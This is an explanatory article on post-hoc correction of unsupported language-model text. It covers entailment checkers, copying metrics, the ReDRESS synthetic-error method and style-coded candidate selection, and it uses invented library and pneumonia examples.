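# Correcting unsupported model text with a trained editor, and choosing among several candidate corrections

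## What does it mean to correct a model's text after it is written?

Post-hoc correction means fixing a language model's text after the model has written it. It is mostly used on text that should be based on given documents, such as a summary of a report or an answer drawn from search results. The aim is to remove statements the documents do not support and keep the rest.

In an invented example, the source reads, "The library board met on Tuesday. It voted to keep the library open until 4 pm on Saturdays. The new hours begin in May." A model summarises this as, "After a petition from parents, the library will stay open until 4 pm on Saturdays." The source gives the closing time but does not mention a petition. An editor could correct the summary in three ways.

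- Delete the sentence. The petition goes, and the closing time goes with it.
- Copy a source sentence into its place: "It voted to keep the library open until 4 pm on Saturdays." Every word is safe, but the reader no longer knows what "it" refers to.
- Rewrite the sentence: "The library will stay open until 4 pm on Saturdays from May." The good detail survives and a second one joins it, but a model has written new words and could have got them wrong.

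Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied all three repairs to 916 real model answers. Their system splits text into claims, meaning single factual statements, so that a repair can change the unsupported part of a sentence and keep the rest. The splitting is imperfect, and one claim still held two facts: "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source gave only the possible prison sentence. Deletion removed both facts, copying produced "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison".

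### Unsupported does not mean false

A statement is unsupported when a reader could not infer it from the source, and a text is faithful when it contains no unsupported statements. A faithful text can be worded differently from the source. The definition of hallucination in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) explicitly excludes paraphrase and anything else a reader can infer from the document.

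Whether a sentence is true is separate from whether the source supports it. If parents really did hand in a petition, the sentence about the library is true but still unsupported. Maynez and colleagues give a real example, a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary misnamed him "Zac Goldwin" but correctly dated the election to 2016, a date that appeared nowhere in the article. A supported sentence can also be false, because if the source has the closing time wrong, a faithful summary repeats the mistake.

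Errors also differ in where their material comes from. An extrinsic hallucination adds information from outside the document, like the petition. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information in the document. For example, another model in the same study wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", when the article mentioned Khan only as Goldsmith's likely rival.

Should a corrector remove true additions as well as false ones? Maynez and colleagues accepted outside knowledge where it made a summary better and kept it factual, though they noted that researchers had reached no consensus. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong, but the models were from 2020 and the share today may be quite different. The better reason to remove both kinds is that an editor with access only to the source cannot distinguish a true addition from an invented one.

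*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" expanded from content not grounded in the input to also include content that is wrong about the world. "Unsupported" refers only to the first kind of content.

### What a checker takes in and gives out

One text is usually said to entail another when a person who reads the first would conclude that the second is most likely true. This is a looser standard than logical proof. Entailment also has a direction. For example, "open until 4 pm on Saturdays" entails "open on Saturday afternoons", but not the reverse.

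A checker is a model that judges whether a source supports a text. An entailment checker does this by predicting the relation between a premise (the source, or passages from it) and a hypothesis (the statement being tested). The classic version outputs one of three labels: entailment, contradiction, or neutral, which means that the hypothesis neither follows from the premise nor conflicts with it. Training neural networks to do this well became practical in 2015, when Bowman, Angeli and colleagues released 570,000 human-labeled sentence pairs in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, about a hundred times more than any earlier collection.

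Correction needs only two labels, supported and unsupported, instead of entailment, neutral and contradiction. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for answers that cite texts and images, counts a statement as grounded only if its label is entailment. *MiniCheck* (Tang et al., 2024) likewise merged contradiction and neutral into one "unsupported" class when training its small checkers.

Most checkers compute a number before they give a verdict. MiniCheck turns each pair of document and claim into a score and calls the claim supported if the score is above 0.5. Mulakkayala and colleagues instead put the question to a general language model and read off the probabilities of its two possible answers:

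$$P(\text{support}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

They caution that this is not a calibrated probability, so a value of 0.8 does not mean that the claim has an 80% chance of being supported. *ThinknCheck* (2026) has its model write out some reasoning before answering YES or NO. When there are several rewrites to choose from, a score can rank them, while a yes or no can only divide them into two groups.

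Checking is hard because one sentence can make several claims, and the evidence for each may be in different places. Tang and colleagues describe a summary sentence in which airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control and experts disagree. In the source interview, the expert disputes the point about labor but concedes the one about weather. The sentence contains four atomic facts, the smallest statements it can be broken into. One of them is unsupported, and a checker has to combine two speakers' remarks to find it.

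Even the best checkers make many mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the top systems reach a balanced accuracy of about 79.5% on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark whose test set has 29,320 human-labelled claims. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing would score 50%.

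Checkers are also used to measure how often models hallucinate. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, asks models to summarise more than 7,700 articles using only the text provided. Its own checker scores each summary from 0 to 1, and scores below 0.5 count as hallucinations. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on 22 October 2026. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%, so waiting for newer models may not fix the problem. These rates are percentages of summaries, not sentences, and they include any mistakes the checker makes.

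### Measuring how much a text copies

The surest way to stay faithful is to copy. Extractive text borrows the source's words and phrases, and abstractive text puts the content in new ones. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, a collection of 1.3 million news summaries, proposed two measures of the difference. Both start by going through the summary from left to right and marking the longest stretches of words that also appear in the source. If *S* is the summary, |*S*| its length in words, and *F* the set of shared stretches *f*, then:

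$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F} |f| \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F} |f|^2$$

Coverage is the share of a summary's words that are copied. Density is the sum of the squared lengths of the copied stretches, divided by the summary's length, so it is higher when words are copied in long stretches than when they are copied singly. In an example from Grusky and colleagues, a ten-word summary with copied stretches of three and four words has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16) / 10 = 2.5.

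The table below shows the results for the library sentences, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The last row is another invented sentence that uses only words from the source.

| Sentence | Coverage | Density | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a petition from parents, the library will stay open until 4 pm on Saturdays. | 0.53 | 2.7 | No |
| The library will stay open until 4 pm on Saturdays from May. | 0.75 | 3.4 | Yes |
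| It voted to keep the library open until 4 pm on Saturdays. | 1.00 | 12.0 | Yes |
| The new board voted on Tuesday to keep the library open in May. | 1.00 | 3.0 | No |

Every word in the last sentence comes from the source, but the sentence is still wrong because "new" describes the hours in the source, not the board. Only density distinguishes it from the accurate copy.

On average, though, models that copy more make fewer errors. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) trained four versions of a headline writer on examples with increasing amounts of copying. From the most abstractive version to the most extractive, coverage rose from 50% to 87%, and the share of human ratings that called the output faithful rose from 72% to 89%, although none of the four was specially trained to be faithful. A corrector can therefore look good merely by copying. Ladhak and colleagues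 recommend comparing a system's faithfulness with that of a baseline that copies the same amount, a measure they call effective faithfulness.

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced another common measure, BERTScore precision, which does not require words to match exactly. It pairs each token (a word or piece of a word) in the tested text with the most similar token in a reference text, using vectors that a language model computes for each token in its context. The score is the average of these similarities, so it is high when everything in the tested text has a close counterpart in the reference.

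However, a sentence can closely resemble its source without being entailed by it. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams et al., 2022) gives the example of a hospital summary that states a chest tube came out "without complications". The matching notes record only that the tube came out, yet the sentence has a BERTScore precision of 88 out of 100.

### Training, decoding, or afterwards

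Correcting text after it is written is one of three ways to reduce a model's errors. In *FACTCORRECTOR*, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) classify methods by when they act. Training-time methods change the generator so that it makes fewer errors, for instance through human feedback or reward models. Generation-time methods act during decoding, when the model produces its output. A critic model may steer each step, or the system may sample many answers and use a critic to pick one. Post-hoc methods correct the finished text.

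The main advantage of correcting text after it is written is that this needs only the generator's text. A company that rents a closed model usually cannot retrain it freely, and retraining a very large model is expensive even for a company that owns it. If a system is already in use, adding a correction stage disrupts it less than replacing its core. A complete answer is also easier to critique than a partial one.

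Correcting text after it is written leaves the generator unchanged, so it keeps making the same mistakes and every output has to be checked. Tang and colleagues calculate that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts. Comparing each fact with five documents requires 130 to 205 separate checks.

The same editor can correct both training data and model output. Adams and colleagues built their editor, which they call the reviser, to clean up human-written summaries before training a clinical summariser on them. They later ran it on a summariser's output.

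Post-hoc correction can be done by the same model that wrote the text. In this approach, called self-correction, the model criticises its answer and revises it, sometimes over several rounds. Alternatively, a separate editor model can rewrite the finished text using its source. The editor's owner can train it for this one job, keep it small, and replace it without changing the generator. The editor may also have different blind spots from the generator, though this isn't guaranteed. Many systems fall between these two designs, since the choice of what finds the errors is separate from the choice of what rewrites the text. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, for example, use an outside critic to find the false claims and collect evidence against them, then give both to any model that can follow instructions, which rewrites the text.

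### The steps in order

Systems differ in the details, and some skip a step, but a full pipeline with a separate editor runs like this.

1. Find the source passages that bear on each sentence. In the data of Adams and colleagues, the notes for one hospital stay average 703 sentences. They match each summary sentence to between one and five of these, its aligned context.

2. Decide what to edit. When cleaning training summaries, Adams and colleagues left a sentence alone if its BERTScore precision against the aligned context was at least 0.75 and the source supported every diagnosis, drug, procedure, treatment and test in it. Of the sentences in their human-written summaries, 59% failed. When correcting a summariser's output they skipped this step and sent every sentence to the editor. Mulakkayala and colleagues repair any claim with a support probability below 0.5.

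3. Write candidates, meaning alternative rewrites of the same sentence or text. One is enough to have a pipeline. Adams and colleagues generated ten for each sentence they revised in the training summaries, with different amounts of copying.

4. Check the candidates against the source, because a rewrite can bring in errors of its own. Mulakkayala and colleagues look for numbers, dates and names that the source lacks, and then run their verifier again on the edited text.

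5. Choose one, or keep the original. Producing more candidates than necessary, scoring each and keeping the best is known as over-generate and re-rank. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, who write one revision at a time, accept it only if the share of supported claims goes up, and otherwise leave the text as it was. Mulakkayala and colleagues do not allow the original back in once their verifier has marked a claim as unsupported. If the rewrite fails its check they try a copied source fragment, and if that fails too they delete the claim.

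## How is an editor trained when no one has written the corrections?

To train an editor directly, someone would have to collect thousands of faulty sentences, find the passages that bear on each one, and write a correct version. With hospital records, this would take a great deal of expert time. In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, Adams and colleagues report that a clinician took four days to rate summaries for just ten patients.

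The researchers took sentences that the source already supported, automatically introduced errors into them, and trained the editor to restore the originals. Each original serves as the correction, so nobody has to write one.

*Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (2020) had already used this idea. It trained a corrector on human-written news summaries, with a wrong entity, number, date or pronoun inserted by rule in 30% of them. *ZINA* (2025), which trains an editor for image descriptions, calls it standard to inject artificial errors into correct sentences. Adams and colleagues differ mainly in how they introduce the errors.

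### The summaries that needed cleaning

MIMIC-III is a public collection of de-identified records from intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. At the end of a stay, a clinician writes a discharge summary. One section, the Brief Hospital Course, explains what happened to the patient, why, and what should happen next. Adams and colleagues use this section as the reference summary, meaning the human-written text that a summariser learns to imitate. The source text is every note written earlier in the stay, an average of 29 notes and 7,553 tokens per stay. The average reference has 370 tokens.

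The clinician often knows things that the notes do not contain. Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same editor, lists possible reasons. Some events happen on the day of discharge, some never reach the notes, some data exist only in structured tables, and note extraction may be incomplete. An average reference mentions 50 medical entities (diagnoses, medications, procedures, treatments and tests), but only 30 of them, or 60%, appear in the source notes. The true gap may be smaller, because the automatic matching could have missed entities that the notes express in other words, and Adams did no large-scale human check.

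A summariser trained on these references learns to mention things that are not in its source. The usual remedy is to discard the bad examples, which works well enough when there are few of them. One such filter kept 99% of the training examples in CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news summaries. In the hospital data, a filter for unsupported content kept about 6,000 of 45,000 examples, and fewer than 2,000 references had no unsupported entities. Adams and colleagues therefore chose to repair the references sentence by sentence.

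### Matching and sorting the sentences

An editor cannot easily use 703 source sentences to fix one summary sentence, so the first job is to find the few that matter. Adams and colleagues compare words by meaning, because clinical notes are full of abbreviations and misspellings that defeat exact matching. As in BERTScore, each token *k* of the summary sentence gets a similarity $a_k(s)$ to its closest match in a source sentence *s*, here with vectors from ClinicalBERT, a language model for clinical text. They then choose the source sentence with the highest weighted average, and lower the weights of the tokens it has covered:

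$$s^* = \arg\max_{s} \frac{\sum_k w_k\, a_k(s)}{\sum_k w_k} \qquad\qquad w_k \leftarrow \min\big(w_k,\; 1 - a_k(s^*)\big)$$

All weights start at 1. A token with a match of 0.9 in the first chosen sentence drops to a weight of 0.1, so the next choice depends mostly on tokens that still lack a match. Without this reweighting, the method could pick five near-copies of the same statement, because clinicians often paste text from one note into the next.

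The search stops at five sentences and drops any sentence that adds almost no new coverage. If a medical entity is still missing from the selection but occurs elsewhere in the notes, the method adds the sentence that uses it in the most similar way. The selected sentences form the aligned context.

A summary sentence then counts as supported if it passes both tests described earlier, one for unsupported entities and one for BERTScore precision. The entity test accepts synonyms, so "IUFD" in a summary matches "stillbirth" in the notes. Of roughly a million sentences, 417,318 passed both tests and 595,300 did not.

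Each test catches errors that the other misses. Among the unsupported sentences, 38% had a high enough BERTScore but contained an unsupported entity, as in the sentence about the chest tube that came out "without complications". Another 15% had no unsupported entity but a low BERTScore. In one of these, social workers had followed a patient after a stillbirth. The notes covered the stillbirth but not social work, which the entity test did not look for. The remaining 47% failed both tests.

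A sentence can pass both tests and still be unfaithful. The paper's example of a supported sentence places a procedure in "the cardiac catheterization laboratory". The context aligned with that sentence mentions the clot, the heparin and the pacing wire, but not the laboratory. Training on this sentence can teach the editor to write details that the context lacks.

### Why the good sentences do the teaching

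Adams and colleagues trained their editor on sentences that needed no editing. A training example needs both a faulty sentence and its correction, and the 595,300 unsupported sentences had no corrections. Generating those corrections automatically would have required the editor they were trying to build.

The 417,318 supported sentences can serve as the corrections, so only their faulty versions have to be made. This is much easier than writing corrections, because there are many ways to spoil a sentence and any of them will do, as long as the result looks like a real mistake. The unsupported sentences are left out of training, and the finished editor rewrites them afterwards.

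Adams and colleagues drew four requirements for realistic mistakes from the real unsupported sentences. A corrupted sentence should read normally, so that a reader can find the problem only by comparing it with the source. It should contain many unsupported entities and stay on the topic of its context. The amount of damage should also vary, because some real sentences need two words removed while others need a complete rewrite.

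Swapping entities by rule gives good control over the number of errors, but the text can be so clumsy that a model can detect the errors without looking at the source. An editor trained on such text could learn to spot bad English instead of unsupported claims. A language model that writes freely produces fluent errors but gives little control over their number. ReDRESS, short for "reference distractor entity set swapping", combines the two methods.

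### How ReDRESS damages a sentence

ReDRESS starts from BART-base, a small language model trained to restore damaged text. Adams and colleagues first train ReDRESS to repair sentences, then change its inputs so that it repairs them incorrectly.

Consider an invented sentence from a discharge summary: "She received ceftriaxone for pneumonia and improved within two days." It contains two entities, the antibiotic ceftriaxone and the diagnosis pneumonia. ReDRESS also builds a list of related entities, the distractor set, by finding the most similar sentences in other discharge summaries and collecting the first 25 distinct medical concepts from them. Suppose four of these are vancomycin, asthma, pleural effusion and oxygen.

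During training, ReDRESS sees the sentence after two kinds of damage.

1. Span deletion removes a stretch of words, here "within two days".
2. Entity swapping exchanges *k* entities between the sentence and the distractor set. With *k* = 1, vancomycin moves into the sentence and ceftriaxone moves into the set. The value of *k* varies, so that on average half of a sentence's entities change places.

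The model's input is now the number 1, the list "ceftriaxone, asthma, pleural effusion, oxygen", and the sentence "She received vancomycin for pneumonia and improved". Its target is the original sentence. To reach it, the model has to reverse one swap, using an entity from the list, and fill in the missing words. In symbols, if *s* is the sentence, $e_s$ its distractor set and *f* the deletion of a span, the model learns

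$$p\big(s \mid k,\; e_{s-k}^{+k},\; f(s)_{-k}^{+k}\big)$$

where the marks −*k* and +*k* mean that *k* entities have left and *k* others have arrived.

A model that does this well would restore the original instead of producing errors. Adams and colleagues therefore make two changes when generating corruptions. They leave the removed entities out of the list, so ceftriaxone is no longer available. They also give the model *k* + 1 instead of *k*, to request one more swap than a correct repair would need.

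In the example, the model now receives the number 2, the list "asthma, pleural effusion, oxygen", and the same damaged sentence. It might write, "She received oxygen for asthma and improved overnight." This sounds like a clinician's writing and is on topic, but the notes support neither the treatment nor the diagnosis.

Adams and colleagues tested ReDRESS by using it to corrupt supported sentences. They compared it with two methods that only swap entities and with versions of ReDRESS that each lacked one component.

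| Method | Hallucination rate | Similarity to original | Coherence | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in random entities of the same type | 45 | 91.5 | 70.0 | 16 |
| Swap in entities from the distractor set | 32 | 93.2 | 73.9 | 14 |
| ReDRESS in full | 38 | 87.0 | 72.6 | 23 |
| ReDRESS without entity swaps | 21 | 90.1 | 67.7 | 21 |
| ReDRESS without the extra swap | 28 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 22 |
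| ReDRESS without hiding removed entities | 27 | 89.7 | 73.4 | 19 |

The hallucination rate is the percentage of entities that are unsupported. The aim was to match the 40% found in the real references, and the full system reached 38%. Removing entity swaps lowered the rate to 21%, and removing one or the other of the two changes lowered it to 28% or 27%, so both changes stop the model from restoring the original. Coherence is a model's estimate of how naturally neighbouring sentences follow each other, and the original sentences scored 75.8. Diversity measures how much two corruptions of the same sentence differ in wording.

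Adams and colleagues' figures show that random entity swaps produce incoherent sentences. They conclude this about entity swaps in general, but swaps from the distractor set were slightly more coherent than ReDRESS's corruptions. ReDRESS clearly adds variety. Its corruptions differed more from the original sentence and from one another, so an editor trained on them has to learn both small and large repairs.

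### Two things to do and two to avoid

The editor also starts from BART-base. It takes a sentence to revise followed by the aligned context, plus two style codes that control how much it copies, and outputs a revised sentence. Each supported sentence yields positive examples of what the editor should output and negative examples of what it should not.

To make training examples, Adams and colleagues run ReDRESS several times on a supported sentence *r*, producing several corrupted versions. The version with the lowest BERTScore precision against the aligned context *S* becomes $\hat r_u$, the most unsupported version, and another, picked at random, becomes $\hat r_c$. They also take a different reference sentence *r*\* from the same hospital stay and its context *S*\*.

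In the invented case, *S* is "Pneumonia on chest x-ray, ceftriaxone started Monday. Much better by Wednesday." The unrelated sentence *r*\* is "She restarted her blood pressure tablets before going home", and its context *S*\* is "BP stable, lisinopril resumed."

| Type | Input | Context | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, $(\hat r_u, S, r)$ | She received oxygen for asthma and improved overnight. | Pneumonia notes | She received ceftriaxone for pneumonia and improved within two days. |
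| Positive, $(r^*, S, r)$ | She restarted her blood pressure tablets before going home. | Pneumonia notes | She received ceftriaxone for pneumonia and improved within two days. |
| Negative, $(\hat r_u, S, \hat r_c)$ | She received oxygen for asthma and improved overnight. | Pneumonia notes | She received vancomycin for a pleural effusion and improved after drainage. |
| Negative, $(r, S^*, r)$ | She received ceftriaxone for pneumonia and improved within two days. | Blood pressure notes | She received ceftriaxone for pneumonia and improved within two days. |

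The asthma sentence is typical. Its structure is sound but its facts are wrong, so the editor can keep the structure and replace the facts. The blood pressure sentence shares nothing with the pneumonia notes. Pairing a context with the wrong sentence in this way gives the editor practice at ignoring the input and summarising the context, which is the best it can do when a real reference sentence is almost entirely unsupported, as some are.

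The negative examples cover two easy mistakes. The editor can replace an unsupported sentence with another unsupported one, or it can return an unsupported input unchanged. The output in the last row is a good sentence about this patient and is wrong only because the blood pressure notes do not support it, so the editor has to use the context to reject it.

### Raising one likelihood and lowering the other

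A text generator assigns a probability to every possible output. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct output. Adams and colleagues want to do this for the positive examples, $Z^+$, and to lower the probability of the outputs in the negative examples, $Z^-$. If $r_{in}$ is the input sentence and $r_{out}$ the output, an objective that fits this aim is

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{Z^+}\big[\log p_\theta(r_{out} \mid r_{in}, S)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{Z^-}\big[\log\big(1 - p_\theta(r_{out} \mid r_{in}, S)\big)\big]$$

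where *θ* stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and *S* for whichever context the example contains. The objective grows as positive outputs become more likely and as negative outputs become less likely.

The equation in both the paper and the thesis has a minus sign between the two terms. Maximising it would make both positive and negative outputs more likely, and minimising it would make both less likely. This is probably an error in the write-up, because the text describes the aim correctly.

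The second term comes from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*. They were trying to stop language models from repeating themselves. When a model always chose the likeliest next token, 43% of the word sequences they counted in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their solution was to penalise tokens that the model should not choose. For an unwanted token *c*, the penalty is

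$$-\log\big(1 - p(c)\big)$$

With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 2.3 if the model assigns the unwanted token a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 if it assigns 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on the mistakes the model is most likely to make.

Welleck and colleagues apply the penalty to individual tokens, while the formula for the editor uses the probability of a whole sentence, which is the product of its token probabilities. If the model gives each token of a 20-token negative a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of only about 0.12. The sentence-level penalty would then be 0.13, although the model is confident about every token, while token-level penalties would add up to 46. Taken literally, the sentence-level formula would make the negatives almost irrelevant. But an editor trained without them led to less faithful summaries, so the actual training probably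 worked token by token.

### The editor learns to undo its corruptor's mistakes

A basic weakness of synthetic corruption is that the editor trains on the corruptor's errors but then has to fix errors from another source. If the two kinds of error differ, the editor may do well in training but poorly in use.

Synthetic errors often do differ from real ones. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) sorted the errors in real news summaries by hand and compared them with errors from rule-based swaps and from low-ranked outputs of a paraphrasing model. Neither synthetic set had the same mix of errors as the real summaries. The real mix also depended on the data. In CNN/DailyMail, many errors came from combining sentences. One summary put two boys from Delaware in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital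 after a trip there. Swapping names does not produce a mistake like this, because every name in it is right.

An editor trained on unsuitable examples can make text worse. In *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*, Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022) applied a corrector trained with the rule-based method from *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* to summaries by a BART model. The summaries' scores from FactCC, an automatic checker, fell from 75.8 to 50.0 on CNN/DailyMail and from 21.9 to 7.0 on XSum, a set of one-sentence BBC summaries. Scores from a second checker, Ent-DAE, barely changed on either set, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but neither checker's scores showed any improvement.

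Balachandran and colleagues then trained an editor on more natural errors. They hid a phrase in a correct summary, had a language model propose replacements, and used the proposals ranked between 5th and 15th, which were fluent but usually wrong. The new editor's FactCC scores were 75.5 on CNN/DailyMail and 23.9 on XSum. Training on these errors prevented nearly all of the damage, but at least by this measure, it brought only a small gain on XSum and none on CNN/DailyMail.

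ReDRESS also produces fluent errors, and in its original use these probably resembled the errors that needed correcting. It learned from discharge summaries to imitate the unsupported sentences that clinicians write in them, and the summariser that Adams and colleagues later corrected had learned from the same kind of text. There is less reason to expect a current general-purpose model to make similar errors.

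Even in the domain it was built for, the editor can make mistakes that entity swapping does not prepare it for. The paper's opening example is a reference sentence about a coughing patient who was given Robitussin and codeine, neither of which appears in the aligned context. The editor removed both drugs and wrote that she "was on BiPAP and had a cough" when she arrived on the floor. BiPAP is a machine that helps a patient breathe through a mask. The paper presents this revision as supported, but the notes contradict it. Emergency staff had put her on BiPAP but transferred her without it, and she spent the night on ordinary nasal oxygen. An entity check would miss this error because "BiPAP" and "cough" both occur in the notes.

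One remedy is to train the editor on the kinds of errors it will have to correct. Yao (2026) tried this in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* with LLaDA2.1-mini, a model that fills in many tokens at once and then edits its own draft. Its developers had trained the editing step on random substitutions, such as "banana" for "capital". Yao let the model guess hidden words and used its wrong guesses as the errors to fix. Accuracy on a set of Chinese school mathematics problems rose from 82.3% to 87.8%. It rose by 0.9 and 1.6 points on two other benchmarks and did not change on a fourth, while the number of edits per 100 tokens fell on all four. The comparison was with the released model, so some of the gain may come from the additional training. The model also edited its own answers without a source document.

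*HalluPeer* (2026) suggests that synthetic errors can be good enough for training, at least for finding mistakes. It trained detectors on peer reviews containing errors inserted by the language model Qwen3-32B, and their performance barely changed on errors inserted by two other models. In a separate test on 1,161 real reviews, a detector trained this way found all 20 genuine hallucinations, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%, or roughly 250 false alarms if the rate applies to whole reviews. An editor that rewrote everything this detector flagged would mostly change text that was already fine.

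The proportion of faulty examples in training also matters. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that trained detectors tend to predict hallucinations about as often as they occurred in their training data, whatever text they are checking. One detector, trained on a dataset in which 96% of examples contained hallucinations, predicted too many in texts that had few. If editors behave the same way, the clinical editor may change text that needs no correction, because every positive example starts from an input that its context does not support. The only example built to repeat its input is a negative one. By contrast, Balachandran and colleagues left 20% of their training summaries uncorrupted so that their editor would learn when to make no changes.

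This gap matters little when the editor cleans reference summaries, because it never receives the supported sentences, but it matters more when the editor corrects a summariser's output and receives every sentence. Adams and colleagues noticed that their editor tended to change mostly supported sentences too much and badly unsupported ones too little, so they added the style codes.

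## How does one editor produce different candidates, and how is one chosen?

Without style codes, an editor has to infer how much of each sentence to change. Deleting "without complications" is enough to fix the sentence about the chest tube, but almost everything in the sentence about Robitussin and codeine must be deleted. A style code specifies a light or a heavy edit, so anyone running the editor can get several different revisions of one sentence by changing the code.

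### Two codes for the size of an edit

The codes in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* are two fractions. With $r_{in}$ for the input sentence, $r_{out}$ for the revision and *S* for the aligned context, they are

$$\text{input code} = \frac{|r_{out} \cap r_{in}|}{|r_{out}|} \qquad\qquad \text{source code} = \frac{|r_{out} \cap S|}{|r_{out}|}$$

The input code is the share of the revision's words that occur in the input sentence, and the source code is the share that occur in the aligned context. A light edit keeps most of the input, so its input code is high. A heavy edit replaces the input's words with words from the context, so it usually has a low input code and a high source code.

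This example reuses the invented pneumonia patient. The input was "She received oxygen for asthma and improved overnight." The context was "Pneumonia on chest x-ray, ceftriaxone started Monday. Much better by Wednesday." The correct revision was "She received ceftriaxone for pneumonia and improved within two days."

The revision has ten words. Five of them ("she", "received", "for", "and", "improved") appear in the input, so the input code is 0.5. Two ("ceftriaxone" and "pneumonia") appear in the context, so the source code is 0.2. The phrase "within two days" appears in neither text, because the notes use "Monday" and "Wednesday" instead. The two codes therefore need not add up to 1.

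The second positive example had the same context and the same correct revision, but its input was "She restarted her blood pressure tablets before going home." The input and the revision now share only the word "she", so the input code drops to 0.1. From pairs like this, the editor can learn to ignore the input and summarise the context when the input code is very low.

During training, Adams and colleagues have the correct revision, so they can compute both fractions exactly. They sort each fraction into one of ten levels by decile and put the codes for the two levels in front of the input.

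### Ten requests for one sentence

A real unsupported sentence has no correct revision yet, so nobody can compute its codes. Adams and colleagues estimate the input code from the two texts they do have:

$$\text{input code} \approx \frac{|r_{in} \cap S|}{|r_{in}|}$$

The share of the input's words that occur in the context determines how much of the revision should come from the input. If the context contains 30% of the input's words, the editor is asked for a revision that takes about 30% of its words from the input.

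The estimate is rough. In the pneumonia example, the input and the notes have no words in common, so the estimate is 0 when the right value is 0.5. It doesn't count "improved" and "much better" as a match, though they mean nearly the same thing, and it counts "she" and "and" as words that need evidence. Real contexts can have five or more sentences and will share more words with the input. Still, human-written summaries have only 46% coverage even when measured against all the notes from a stay, so the estimate will often be low for a sentence that is mostly right. A low input code prompts the editor to make heavy edits, which may bring back some of the over-editing that the codes were meant to prevent.

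Adams and colleagues run the editor with the same sentence, context and input code but deliberately vary the source code to get ten candidates that copy different amounts from the notes.

The editor follows the source code only loosely. The correlation between the requested level of copying and the amount the output copies is 0.62, so the code accounts for about 38% (0.62²) of the variation in copying. Some of the ten requests may therefore produce the same sentence.

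In one published set of candidates, the revisions at low source codes mention the third ventricle, one of the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, without support from the notes. As the source code rises, the wording moves fairly smoothly toward that of the notes, and the ventricle disappears. The revisions instead mention herniation, a displacement of brain tissue, which was in the aligned context but missing from the input sentence. The codes are only meant to set how much text is copied, yet here changing them also changed the facts. This is plausible in general, because a revision that takes most of its words from the notes has little room for anything else, but a single example chosen by the researchers cannot show how often it happens.

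### Three rules for choosing

Adams and colleagues used two rules to clean reference summaries and a third to correct a summariser's output.

The "Less Abstractive" rule picks the candidate with the highest BERTScore precision against the aligned context. Because this score measures resemblance, the rule favors copying. The "More Abstractive" rule subtracts a penalty from the same score based on density, which rises with the length of copied stretches. It can therefore select a candidate that matches the context slightly less closely but has more original wording.

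The rule for correcting output is to take the candidate with the highest entailment prediction from a checker model, breaking ties in favour of the most abstractive one. The checker was SciFive, a biomedical language model further trained on MedNLI, a set of clinical sentence pairs that clinicians labelled for entailment.

The table applies all three rules to five invented candidates for the pneumonia sentence. The coverage and density figures are calculated, but the BERTScores, the entailment labels and the penalty of 0.05 times the density are made up.

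| Candidate | Coverage | Density | BERTScore precision | After penalty | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. She received oxygen for a lung infection and improved overnight. | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | No |
| B. She took an antibiotic for pneumonia and improved within days. | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | Yes |
| C. She started ceftriaxone for pneumonia and was better by Wednesday. | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.82 | Yes |
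| D. Ceftriaxone started Monday for pneumonia, and she was much better by Wednesday. | 0.67 | 2.2 | 0.91 | 0.80 | Yes |
| E. Pneumonia on chest x-ray, ceftriaxone started Monday. | 1.00 | 7.0 | 0.99 | 0.64 | Yes |

Ranking by BERTScore precision alone selects E, which is copied directly from the notes. E leaves out the patient's recovery, but this doesn't lower its score because precision measures only whether the candidate's words have counterparts in the context. Entailment doesn't penalize omissions either, since a text that leaves something out can still follow from its source.

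With the penalty, C wins, but the result depends on how heavy the penalty is. At 0.01 times the density, E would win again, and at 0.2 times the density, B would win.

The entailment rule also selects B, because the checker accepts four candidates equally and B copies the least of the four. If the checker returned probabilities instead of labels, exact ties would be rare. E might then get the highest probability, since a copied sentence is the easiest kind to verify. A system that uses probabilities could still prefer new wording by treating every candidate above some threshold as tied.

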